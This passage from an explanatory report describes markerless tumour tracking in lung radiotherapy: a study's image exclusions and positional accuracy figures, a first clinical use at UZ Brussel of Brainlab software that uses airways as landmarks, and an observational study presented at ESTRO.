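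The system took an image after every 200 monitor units of beam output, or about 23 per session. A separate system that monitors breathing from outside the body kept the beam within a 3 mm window, so the patients did not depend on the tracker alone. A physicist checked every tracked position by eye. Of 1,269 images, 47 were excluded because the network or the template matching had gone wrong. The other 96.3% were kept, but without markers the physicist's judgement was the only reference.

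In the remaining images, the tumour was within 5 mm of its planned position for 94.9% of the treatment time and within 3 mm for 84.5%. Fu and colleagues suggest that tracking could allow narrower margins if staff also corrected the movement, for instance by shifting the couch. The excluded images slightly weaken this case. If the tumour had been more than 5 mm away in all of them, and each image represented an equal share of the time, the 94.9% figure would fall to about 91%.

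In the most recent first use, the university hospital UZ Brussel treated a patient with the clinical version of new software from Brainlab, according to ICT&health's *UZ Brussel bestraalt longtumoren zonder invasieve markers* (2026), published on 2 December. The software identifies structures on the CT that move with the tumour, such as airways, and uses them as landmarks. The patient briefly holds their breath while cameras and X-ray images confirm that the tumour is in the right place. Either a neural network or conventional image analysis could identify such landmarks, so this treatment cannot be counted as a clinical use of deep learning.

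Clinics already had some experience with markerless breath-hold treatment. ESTRO's May 2026 congress programme, *Managing patient motion in daily clinical practice*, lists a prospective observational study by Thierry Gevaert from Belgium with ExacTrac Dynamic, a Brainlab positioning system. An observational study can show how the method performs in the patients it happens to include. For software that relies on airways, the most important stress test would move the tumour and the airways separately, because the distance between them could change if the tumour shrinks or the lung partly collapses between fractions.
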